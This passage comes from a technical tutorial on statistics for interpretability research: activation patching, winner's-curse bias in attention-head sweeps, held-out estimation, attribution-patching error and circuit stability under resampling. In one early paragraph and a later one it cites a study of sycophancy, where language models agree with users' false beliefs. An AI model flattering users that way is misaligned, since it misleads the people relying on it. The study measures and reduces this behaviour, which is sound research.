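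Researchers can use the same δ to show that an effect is negligible. If the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ, they can reject an effect of size δ or larger, in either direction, at the 5% level. The cell with a mean of 0.02 logits easily meets this condition, although its mean is also significantly different from zero. If the interval crosses δ or −δ, the result is inconclusive. Classifying cells this way is more informative than calling every nonsignificant cell inactive.

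No formula determines δ, so the researcher has to choose it. One option is to set it to a share of the distance between the clean and corrupted runs. For the TransformerLens pair, 2% of that distance is 0.14 logits. The researcher has to choose δ before seeing the results, since they could otherwise set it just below the effect they want to report.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, set such a margin in advance for a related question about sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false belief. Pandey trained two models to be less sycophantic and tested whether a classifier that detects sycophancy from their activations could still recognise false statements. The margin was ±0.05 on a standard measure of classifier accuracy, and the estimated changes were below 0.026. Pandey also notes that the confidence intervals before and after training overlap.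 To establish equivalence, however, the interval for the change itself has to lie within the margin.

### Comparing with a randomised network

Even a large effect may say little about what a network has learned, because the architecture alone can produce it. The appendix of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a formal test for this. The researcher runs the full analysis on the trained network, then repeats it on B copies with random weights. If T is the result for the trained network, the p-value is

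p = (1 + number of random networks with a result of at least T) / (B + 1)

The paper applied this test to probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that predict a property from activations. In an experiment with 1,000 IMDb sentences and 100 random networks, probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer was distinguishable from the random networks. Probes can predict sentiment from a random network because enough of the information in a review's words survives random processing. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

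A third experiment used probes to predict the locations of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. It randomised the processing layers but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. With random layers, this fell to 38% by the end of the network. Probes did slightly better on the trained layers than on the random ones, and clearly better by the final layers. Keeping the embeddings made it possible to measure what the trained layers add, whereas randomising everything would also have removed what the embeddings had learned. Shuffled labels and partly trained networks test other explanations.

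None of these experiments involved patching, where the choice of metric needs care. Some cells have a recovery of 1 in any network, trained or random. If the prompts differ in one token, patching that token's embedding turns the corrupted input into the clean one. Patching the last token after the final layer replaces everything that determines the next word. The two ends of the coloured path in a typical heatmap therefore follow from the architecture, and only the route between them can reflect training. Raw logits make the comparison with an untrained network too easy to pass. An untrained network barely prefers one name to the other, so almost any active cell in a trained network would have a larger effect.

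A heatmap of 180 randomised-network tests also needs a correction for multiple comparisons. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is .0099, far above the Bonferroni threshold of .00028. Reaching it would take 3,599 random networks. Recording only the largest standardised result from each network reduces this to 19, because the p-value then only has to reach .05. The null hypothesis here concerns the whole network, unlike the null in a comparison with matched random components of the same model.

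### Corrections in patching studies from 2026

Patching papers often correct for multiple testing in summary comparisons rather than across a full heatmap. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* uses Benjamini–Hochberg for comparisons between groups of queries or runs, and corrects across the layers of each model, so the 5% false discovery rate applies to each model separately. A paper with 12 heatmaps of 180 cells each has 2,160 tests. If it picks its headline result from the whole collection, the correction should cover all of them.

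Cui and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the 119 tests that compared their estimates from 50 and 100 pairs. Finding no significant differences was the reassuring outcome, and the correction makes it more likely, so the uncorrected count of five tests with p-values below .05 is better evidence.

Pandey's sycophancy study tested three interventions, including activation patching, on each of six models. After Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all 18 cells, 14 remained significant, including all six for activation patching. In two of the other four, the model already agreed with the user every time, so the intervention could not increase agreement.

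The corrected p-values for activation patching were .023 in Qwen3-8B and .017 in Llama-3.1-70B. Reversing the Benjamini–Hochberg correction gives original p-values of about .018 and .012. Neither would be significant under Bonferroni or Holm, each of which would have left 12 of the 18 cells significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction covers only the final grid, in which each patching cell tests a whole set of attention heads, and not the earlier search that selected those heads.

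## Effects of components chosen from a sweep

After a sweep, researchers usually report the components with the largest effects. Each estimate is the true mean effect plus sampling error, and a component is more likely to rank near the top if its error is positive. The largest estimates therefore tend to be too high, a bias that statisticians call the winner's curse. It is one result of circular analysis, or "double dipping", which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes as using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it.

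### 144 heads with the same effect

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Suppose a simulation gives every head a true mean effect of 0.10 logits, with a standard deviation of 1 logit across prompts and independent errors. With 100 prompt pairs, each standard error is 0.10. Over many simulated sweeps, the five largest estimates have these averages:

| Rank in the sweep | On the prompts that selected the head | On 100 new pairs |
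|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The top five heads appear to have three times the effect of a typical head, although all 144 have the same true effect. The ordinary 95% interval for the top head excludes the true value in 97% of sweeps. The five lowest estimates average −0.12, so a researcher might also report heads that seem to suppress the right answer.

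Correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove this bias. Every head here has a real effect, so any head that passes a Bonferroni correction is a true positive. But it can pass only if its estimate exceeds about 0.36, which is more than three times its true effect.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the best-measured of K candidates overstates its true effect, on average:

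overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the K estimates, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal values, about 2.63 for 144 heads. In the simulation h² is 0 and σ is 0.10, so the overstatement is 0.26. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.30, h² would be 0.9, σ would be 0.32 and the overstatement would fall to 0.08.

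Zrnic and Fithian (2024) likewise note in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that the bias is worst when many candidates are nearly tied for first place. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that uncorrected estimates perform increasingly well relative to corrected ones as the true means move apart. In a real sweep, one or two heads often have much larger effects than the rest and would rank first on almost any set of prompts. The bias matters more for heads further down the list, where several of similar strength could take each place.

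### Estimating on new prompts

The simplest remedy is to choose components on one set of prompts and estimate their effects on another. The errors in the second set are independent of the choice, so the ordinary confidence intervals are valid again. The second step usually takes less compute than the sweep. For example, sweeping 144 heads on 100 pairs takes 14,400 patched runs, while measuring five chosen heads on 1,000 new pairs takes 5,000.

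If the claim extends beyond the templates in the sweep, the second set of prompts needs different templates. Otherwise a head that happens to respond strongly to one template will look strong in both sets. The second set can also be used only once, because a researcher who changes the list of heads after seeing the results and then measures again on the same prompts is selecting and testing on the same data.

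When new prompts are unavailable, Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction gives a valid interval for the top component from the original data. It widens the interval to account for other components that could have ranked first by chance. In the simulation, where this is true of all the heads, the interval for a top estimate of 0.36 runs from about 0 to 0.72. If one head instead measured 1.00 and the other 143 all measured 0.10, a lead of nine standard errors, the interval would run from about 0.64 to 1.22, compared with 0.80 to 1.20 without correction. With a lead of 15 standard errors, the correction almost disappears.

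Heimersheim and Nanda make a related distinction between exploratory and confirmatory patching. In exploratory patching, researchers form a hypothesis by patching components one at a time, using prompts that differ in one narrow respect. In confirmatory patching, they test the hypothesis by patching many components at once, using prompts that vary everything the proposed circuit should respond to. For example, they might corrupt every component outside the circuit and check whether the model still shows the behaviour.

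This confirmatory test changes the intervention and the prompt population, whereas held-out estimation changes only the sample. Researchers need both, because a confirmatory test on the prompts from the sweep would still be circular. If an effect shrinks when the prompts become more varied, the cause could be selection bias or the new population. Researchers can separate these explanations by first measuring the chosen components on new prompts of the original narrow kind.

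### A held-out test of head ablations

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) used held-out prompts to study copying in GPT-2 small. Each prompt lists four random words and then repeats the first three, so the correct next word is the fourth. Huang removed each of the 144 heads in turn by setting its output to zero, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. Accuracy would have been a poor metric because the intact model was right 99.5% of the time, and removing a head can lower the model's confidence a lot without changing its answer.

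Half of the 200 examples were used to select the five heads with the largest effects, and the other half to measure those effects. Across all 144 heads, the rank correlation between effects in the two halves was 0.974. On the held-out half, removing one of the selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 nats (natural-log units), with a 95% bootstrap interval of 0.353 to 0.474. A drop of 0.412 nats cuts the word's probability by about a third.

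Selection bias was probably tiny in this case. The correlation suggests that sampling noise accounts for about 3% of the variance between heads, and Huang's results imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 nats across heads. With these values, the formula above gives an overstatement of less than 0.01 nats. But Huang could not have known this without a second set of prompts. Both halves came from the same generator, so their agreement doesn't show that the same heads would matter for other kinds of copying.

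To test whether removing any five heads would have done similar damage, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 sets matched to the selected heads by layer. Each layer-matched set had three heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11, and excluded the selected heads. Huang then repeated the experiment on DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads.

| Average effect on held-out prompts, in nats | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
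|---|---|---|
| Selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Middle 90% of random sets | −0.033 to 0.113 | −0.026 to 0.231 |
| Layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Middle 90% of layer-matched sets | 0.001 to 0.098 | −0.017 to 0.128 |

Huang used the same Monte Carlo p-value formula as in the comparison with randomised networks, but with random sets of heads instead of networks. In GPT-2 small, none of the 1,000 random sets did as well as the selected heads, so p is 1/1,001, or .001, the smallest value that 1,000 draws can give. The layer-matched comparison also gave .001.

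This test is meaningful only on held-out prompts. On the prompts used to select them, the top five heads always have a higher average than any other five, so the p-value would be about .001 even for the 144 identical heads in the simulation.

Huang averaged the stored effects of single heads, so the controls required no extra runs and 0.412 is the average effect of removing one head. The experiment did not measure the effect of removing all five at once.

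The evidence that these heads are specific to copying is weaker. Huang also measured them on simple addition, and their average effect was 0.139 nats larger on copying. Removing one of them therefore had an effect of about 0.273 nats on addition, two-thirds of the effect on copying. The middle 90% of random sets had differences between −0.130 and 0.163 nats, and the p-value was .078. Huang committed in advance to a single rerun with 500 examples per task. In the rerun, the selected heads still had larger effects than both kinds of random heads (p = .001), but the difference between tasks fell to 0.056 nats (p = .274). In DistilGPT2 the difference between tasks was 0.492 nats (p = .001). So the selected heads in GPT-2 small clearly matter more than most heads, but much of their effect may be general disruption.

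### One random set is not enough

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, show how misleading a single random comparison can be. They used 12 methods to select sets of 100 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, each based on how strongly heads attended to the relevant part of an image. They then forced each set to attend either to the region with the right answer or to a region with a wrong one, and compared the probability of the right answer.

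The selected sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17 on this test, while individual layer-matched random sets scored between −0.34 and 0.84, so a researcher who drew only one random set could have reached almost any conclusion. None of the 12 selected sets did significantly better than its random counterparts.

A second test stopped the heads from attending to the image at all. Here the two strongest sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, against almost zero for random heads. Kadir and Sonntag compared these two with 250 random sets each, instead of the 20 they used for the others. With 20 sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 = .048, and the Holm correction over 12 selected sets would raise it to .57. With 250, the smallest possible p-value is 1/251 = .004, so the corrected value can be as low as .048.

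They also found that rankings from two random halves of the data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads, but the median overlap fell to 49 when they changed which tokens' attention counted towards the ranking. Near-perfect agreement on held-out data is therefore weak evidence that a different design would select the same heads.

### From ablation to patching

Huang's ablations remove an activation, whereas patching replaces it with one from another prompt. Zeroing a head removes everything it contributes, while patching tests only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts reveals components that distinguish the two people, but not those that establish that the answer is a country. So a general-purpose head could rank high in an ablation study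 but have no effect when patched. Zero may also be a value that the head never produces in normal use, so zeroing it can cause additional damage unrelated to the task.

The size of Huang's effects therefore doesn't carry over to patching, but patching still needs held-out prompts, matched random components and a continuous metric. Patching code should also be checked for an error Huang found in an existing program, which zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the model had already mixed the heads together. The resulting effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common. A patch at the same point would make the same mistake, and new prompts would not reveal it because a wrong measurement can replicate.

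Patching also needs controls for the source prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, selected five heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whose removal lowered the log-probability of right answers about clock times by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. Quirke then copied the activation of one of these heads from one problem into another. The log-probability of the first problem's answer rose by 1.209 nats when the first problem added times and the second subtracted them, and by 1.338 when both used the same operation. The head was evidently carrying something broader than the operation, though the first result alone would have suggested that it carried the instruction to add.

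### Components that a gradient screen misses

In large models, researchers often screen components with attribution patching and then run exact patching on only the highest-ranked ones. Exact patching reveals which of those effects were overestimated, but it misses components whose effects were so badly underestimated that they weren't selected. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) notes that splitting the sample prevents the winner's curse when the estimates are unbiased. Gradient estimates, however, can be biased in the same way on every prompt, so using new prompts doesn't solve the problem of missed components.

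Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identify two common causes of missed components:

- **Saturated attention.** If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change barely moves it, so the gradient is close to zero. A full swap might still move the attention elsewhere.
- **Cancellation.** A component's direct effect on the output can nearly cancel its indirect effect through later layers. A small error in the approximation can then make the estimate far too small.

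Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights instead of approximating them. To reduce cancellation, it averages the sizes of several estimates, each of which blocks the gradient through a different layer. It can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues add a test that puts an upper limit on the largest effect still hidden among those they have not patched exactly:

1. Set aside the top-ranked components for exact patching. In their main example there are 1,024.
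2. Draw a prompt pair at random, and a random subset that includes each remaining component with a small probability q, such as 0.03.
3. Patch the whole subset at once and record the change in the output. Repeat this many times.
4. Estimate each component's effect as the average change when the subset included it minus the average change when it didn't.
5. For a threshold θ, test the null hypothesis that the component's effect is at least θ in size. The test statistic is t = (θ − |estimated effect|) / standard error, from Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups of runs to have different variances.
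6. Take the largest p-value over all the components. The upper limit is the smallest θ for which this p-value is below the chosen level, such as .01.

To show that no component has a large effect, the researcher reverses the usual null hypothesis and tests, for each component, the null that its effect is θ or more. The researcher does not need to correct for the number of components, because concluding that every effect is below θ requires every test to reject.

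Suppose 10,000 unverified components have no effect, and the results of 4,000 runs have a standard deviation of 0.5. With q = 0.03, each component is in about 120 runs, and its estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.046. The largest of the 10,000 estimates will be around 0.19 by chance, and the 99% limit adds 0.11, for a total of about 0.30. Four times as many runs would halve this total. Patching every component exactly on just one prompt pair would take 10,000 runs.

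The limit depends on the effect of patching a subset being close to the sum of the separate effects. Under a simple model of pairwise interactions, Kramár and colleagues show that the estimate for a component is off by q times the sum of its interactions with all the others. If these add up to −2 and q is 0.03, a true effect of 0.10 appears as 0.04, however many runs there are. The limit also depends on the t-test's assumption that the results are roughly normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found that this was usually true of the data they inspected, but they suggest that a bootstrap test may be more reliable.

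The limit applies to the mean effect over the prompt distribution. A component that matters for only one name in the IOI task can have a small mean effect that stays below the limit. Backup heads, which take over when another component fails, can also reduce the measured effect of an important head, even with exact patching.

### What work from 2026 adds

*When Attribution Patching Lies* traces most of the gradient error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch. Curvature across the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as curvature at the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Local repairs like those in AtP* are therefore incomplete. In GPT-2 small, head L4H11 ranks seventh on the IOI task by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4.

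The paper proposes a reliability score that needs no exact patching:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 · |gradient estimate|)

Here δ is the change in the activation, and H contains the second derivatives of the metric with respect to that activation. Half the numerator is the size of the first term the gradient estimate leaves out. L4H11 has a score of 1.32, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3.

In Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off, and about 3% of the unflagged ones must therefore have been too. The score is useful for choosing which components to patch exactly, but an estimate with a low score can still be badly wrong.

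Adding the missing term to the estimate moved L4H11 up to 12th place. For the five strongest components on the IOI task in GPT-2, the correction reduced the average error from 18% to 12%, and to 3% when the patch was divided into five smaller steps. But in Pythia-410M, the one-step correction increased the error from 22% to 47%, and using five steps only brought it down to 18%.

On a single prompt, the errors in attribution patching's estimates tend to have the same sign for many components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* therefore patches a small, representative sample of components exactly, takes the median error and adds it to the estimates for the rest. In Gemma-2-9B, this gave an average error 17% to 26% lower than spending the same computing time on exact patches of the top-ranked components.

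Selection bias returns if the researcher estimates the correction from the top-ranked components instead of a representative sample, because their errors are not typical of the rest. This shortcut increased the overall error in eight of nine settings and almost doubled it on the IOI task in Gemma-2-9B.

A component's errors also recur across prompts, so the method can estimate a correction from earlier prompts and apply it to later ones. This correction reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual recall task. On the IOI task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%, probably because it was estimated from components with large estimated effects. Even where the error fell, the corrected averages were not clearly better at identifying the ten strongest components.

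## How much a discovered circuit changes when the prompts are resampled

Picking five heads from a sweep is circuit discovery on a small scale. Automated methods pick tens or thousands of edges, and the result is a set rather than a number, so the formula for a standard error doesn't apply. Researchers can still measure how much the circuit depends on the prompts by resampling the prompts, running the discovery method again and comparing the circuits.

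### From edge scores to a circuit

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use a pipeline that many later studies share:

1. Score every edge on each prompt pair. Their method, EAP-IG, is a version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs.
2. Combine each edge's scores over the prompts, usually by averaging.
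3. Start at the output and work backwards, adding the highest-scoring edges that feed components already in the circuit, until it has a set number of edges.
4. Remove any component left without a connection on either side.

Step 3 turns scores into yes-or-no decisions, and many edges can have scores close to the cut-off. Suppose a circuit keeps the five highest-scoring of these eight edges:

| Edge | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
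|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Resampled prompts | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

No score changes by more than 0.03, but the circuit changes from A, B, C, D, E to A, B, D, F, G. Searching backwards from the output can magnify such a change. If three earlier edges reach the output only through E, the circuit loses them when it loses E.

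The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits:

J = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit

Here the circuits have three edges in common out of the seven that appear in either one, so J is 0.43. The index is lower than the fraction of edges that remain after resampling, because each replacement adds an edge to the denominator. For two circuits of equal size, that fraction is 2J/(1 + J), or 60% in this example.

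### One hundred resampled datasets

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets for each combination of task and model and ran the whole EAP-IG pipeline on each dataset. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B (2024), one trained to follow instructions and one not. The researchers also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

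Under the bootstrap, the mean Jaccard index was 0.561 and the mean circuit error was 0.440. Two equal-sized circuits with that index share about 72% of their edges. This is far more than expected by chance, since two random sets of 20 edges from GPT-2 small's 32,491 would almost never share one. When the researchers generated fresh datasets instead of resampling one, the Jaccard index rose to 0.790 and the error fell to 0.300.

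Repeated prompts probably do not explain the bootstrap's extra variability, because two resamples should differ about as much as two fresh datasets of the same size. Average edge scores vary around the original average by about one standard error from resample to resample, and averages from fresh datasets vary around the population mean by about the same amount. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts in the original, which makes it roughly as informative about the population as half as many fresh prompts, but the Jaccard index compares resamples with each other rather than with the population.

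The results for each task suggest a different explanation. The table covers eight combinations, since the detailed results omit GPT-2 small on Greater-Than.

| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, fresh | Error, original prompts | Error, bootstrap | Error, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
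| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Circuit error was already high on the original prompts, and the bootstrap hardly changed it. About 95% of the gap in error between bootstrap and fresh datasets comes from IOI. For that task, the study used both a ready-made dataset and a prompt generator. The bootstrap probably resampled the dataset, while the fresh prompts came from the generator. If so, the comparison is partly between two kinds of IOI prompt. The gap in overlap is smallest for subject-verb agreement, where all the prompts came from one generator.

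EAP-IG's overlap of 0.561 also depends on the number of prompts, which the study does not state, and should rise as that number grows.

### A proposed minimum of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a stable circuit should have a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. In their bootstrap results, only the GPT-2 small circuit for subject-verb agreement meets this criterion, and it has a single edge.

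The threshold is much stricter for small circuits than for large ones. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit gives an index of 6/8 = 0.75, which fails, while replacing 110 edges in a 1,000-edge circuit gives 890/1,110 = 0.802, which passes. One of the Llama circuits for IOI had only seven edges on the original prompts, which may partly explain the low overlap on that task.

Circuits that overlap heavily across resamples can still be inaccurate. When Méloux and colleagues replaced the usual corruption with random noise, the circuits found at high noise levels were more stable but reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. A paper that reports overlap therefore needs to report circuit error too. This error is best measured on prompts that weren't used for discovery, though Méloux and colleagues followed the common practice of using the same prompts for both.

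Prompts that share templates again call for the cluster bootstrap, especially when templates use different circuits, as Wu and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement.

The compute needed for 100 resamples depends on the discovery method. EAP-IG's edge scores can be stored for each prompt (3.2 million numbers for GPT-2 small and 100 prompts), so each resample only requires averaging the scores and selecting edges again. Methods that test edges in sequence have to run the model again for each resample. ACDC, for example, removes an edge whenever patching it changes the output by less than a threshold. In a study described below, 75 ACDC circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, so 100 resamples of one circuit would take roughly 1,000 GPU-hours.

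### Minor edges count as much as vital ones

The Jaccard index gives every edge the same weight, so it can fall less when a circuit loses its strongest edge than when it loses two weaker ones. In the eight-edge example, replacing C and E with F and G lowered the index to 0.43, although the two strongest edges stayed. Replacing only A, the strongest edge, with F would lower it to 4/6 = 0.67.

Weighting each edge by its original score reverses the order of the two changes. The first keeps edges with a total score of 1.82 out of a combined 2.65, or 0.69, and the second keeps 1.36 out of 2.46, or 0.55. The weights are estimates, and for EAP-IG they are estimates of an approximation, so a paper should report both the weighted and unweighted versions.

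The frequency with which each edge is selected shows which edges are stable, which a single average overlap does not. Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for one task in GPT-2 small by varying the resampling and several settings of the method together. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. Of these, 94 were in at least 30% of the circuits and seven were in more than 80%. The most frequent edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, was in 91.5%.

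### Different edges, same mechanism?

Two circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. They drew the words from four bands by how common they were in the training data, and added a mixed condition. In each of five Pythia models, they ran ACDC on three independent datasets per condition, with 1,050 prompts per run.

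Even within one band, circuits from different datasets had a mean Jaccard index of 0.795 in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, and 0.385 in the largest, with 1.4 billion. All five models would fall below the 0.8 threshold. But when the researchers tested a circuit from one dataset on prompts from another, its accuracy was between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy on its own dataset's test prompts.

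That comparison shows that each circuit works on new prompts. It can't show that two circuits work in the same way, because two different mechanisms could both generalise. Better evidence comes from the edges that the circuits share. The researchers compared three sets of edges:

- Edges found in all five conditions retained 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model, but only 14% in the largest.
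- Edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap to the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters.
- Edges found in only one condition had an accuracy of zero by themselves.

So most of the unstable edges were unnecessary as long as the circuit included the edges that most circuits shared. But keeping only the edges that every run selected would have been a mistake, particularly in the largest model. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running discovery on at least three datasets, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that most runs select.

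These results depend on removing every edge outside the circuit. Many evaluations keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the discovery method rejected. Keeping these connections raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, enough to make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete.

To check that their method could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers either to copy a word from the prompt or to recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. Circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.789, while circuits for different tasks had an index of 0.211 and transferred poorly. The two tasks require different answers, so a circuit for one should fail on the other. This control therefore does not show whether the method would distinguish two mechanisms that give the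 same answer.

Their activation patching experiment has a similar weakness. They copied the residual stream at the last token from one prompt to another. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same frequency band. But in three of the five models, they report the last layer, where the patch replaces everything that determines the next word.

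The study therefore gives good reason not to infer different mechanisms from low overlap. It is weaker evidence that the mechanisms are identical. It covers one family of models and one main task, with a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement.

### Using resamples to choose edges

Some methods use resampling to build the circuit as well as to check it. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, noticed that 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI had a positive EAP-IG score in some samples of the data and a negative one in others. Their filter computes each edge's score on ten bootstrap datasets and keeps the edge only if this interval lies on one side of a threshold:

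mean ± 1.96 · SD / √10

The standard deviation of the ten bootstrap scores (SD) is already the standard error. Dividing it by √10 makes the interval about a third of the proper width, and more resamples would shrink the interval towards zero. With a threshold of zero, more than half of the edges with no true effect would pass. The filter removes the least stable edges, but it doesn't test them at the 95% level.

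On validation data, the filter improved one measure of circuit quality in all six combinations of model and task but worsened another in four. The first measure averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes and rewards circuits that perform better than the full model. The second is the distance from the full model's behaviour. For GPT-2 small on IOI, the first rose from 2.93 to 3.19 and the second from 0.041 to 0.097. On the test data, Nikankin and colleagues combined the filter with a different selection algorithm, and the first measure improved in four of six cases. They did not report whether the filtered circuits overlapped more from one sample to another.

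### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, go further and offer a guarantee. Their method deletes each prompt at random with probability p, runs discovery on what remains and repeats this 1,000 times. An edge enters the circuit if the evidence shows that its true selection rate exceeds a threshold τ. If its rejection rate exceeds τ, the edge stays out, and otherwise the method abstains and leaves it out of the final circuit. The guarantee covers any r insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

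r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The formula follows from the fact that changing a prompt can affect a run only if that prompt is not deleted. With a deletion probability of p = 0.95, the chance that at least one of nine changed prompts is kept is 1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.37. An edge selected in more than 90% of runs would therefore still be selected in more than 53% after the changes. With ten changes, a majority is no longer guaranteed, so r is 9.

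This argument shows only that the edge keeps its majority, which is weaker than the paper's theorem that the certified decision stays the same. An edge whose selection rate falls from 91% to 54% still has its majority but is below τ, so the method would abstain, which removes the edge from the circuit.

With EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the ordinary ones at 100% accuracy on new prompts of the same kind, using 58% fewer edges on IOI and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. On IOI prompts with added distractions, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy and the ordinary one 99%, and the certified circuit had 40% fewer edges. These figures favour the method somewhat, because Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of τ and p and reported the best for each task and type of test prompt. The certified IOI circuit is still large, with about 4,200 edges.

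The guarantees for the language tasks cover from 8 to 59 changes in a dataset of 100 prompts. None covers a completely new sample, which can change all 100. The largest guarantees, of 42 or more, rely on deleting 99% of the prompts in each run. About 37% of those runs would have no prompts left, so no edge could be selected in as many as 85% of runs unless the program handled the empty ones specially. Redrawing the empty runs, for instance, would break the theorem's assumption that each prompt is deleted independently. The guarantees of 8 and 9, which rely on deleting 95%, are barely affected because fewer than 1% of their runs would be empty.

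### Instability and non-identifiability

More prompts help when the edges near the cut-off have different true scores. Suppose the scores in the earlier example, 0.21 for E and 0.20 for F, are the true means, and the difference between the two edges' scores on each prompt has a standard deviation of 0.2. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.02, so F outranks E in about 31% of datasets. With 1,600 prompts, F outranks E in about 2%.

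Non-identifiability is a different problem, in which several circuits fit the model's behaviour equally well. If E and F have exactly the same true score, the choice between them is random at any sample size. If E's true score is slightly higher, E is selected every time when the sample is large, and the Jaccard index approaches 1 even though a circuit with F instead would be just as good. High overlap under resampling therefore can't establish that a circuit is the only one that fits.

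Changing the method while keeping the prompts fixed can reveal alternative circuits that resampling misses. Méloux and colleagues did this for the instruction-trained Llama on Greater-Than. Five of seven settings gave circuits with the same error, 0.20, and the same average divergence from the full model's output. Their Jaccard indices with a median circuit ranged from 0.086 to 0.571. The identical scores could mean that the circuits are equally good, or that they are all so small that they reproduce little more than the corrupted run. The comparison is convincing only if each circuit clearly outperforms an empty one.

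Removing each circuit from the full model also tests whether the circuits are independent. A model with two fully independent routes to the answer should still succeed after losing one. In the copying study, removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to at most 0.44%. The alternative circuits in those models must therefore share some essential connections, even where most of their edges differ.

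## Hypothesis tests of circuit claims

A paper about a circuit usually claims that the circuit behaves like the full model, that the rest of the model can't do the task without it, and that it contains no unnecessary parts. Resampling the prompts doesn't test these claims, because a circuit can be stable across resamples and still be wrong.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* set out an early general method for testing such explanations. A researcher writes the explanation as a small diagram of steps and states which part of the network carries out each one. If the explanation is right, activations that it treats as equivalent should be interchangeable. For example, suppose the explanation is that a unit checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Replacing the unit's activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4) should make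 no difference, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. Activations that play no part in the explanation can be replaced with those from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output, makes all these replacements in the same run and compares the average performance with the intact model's.

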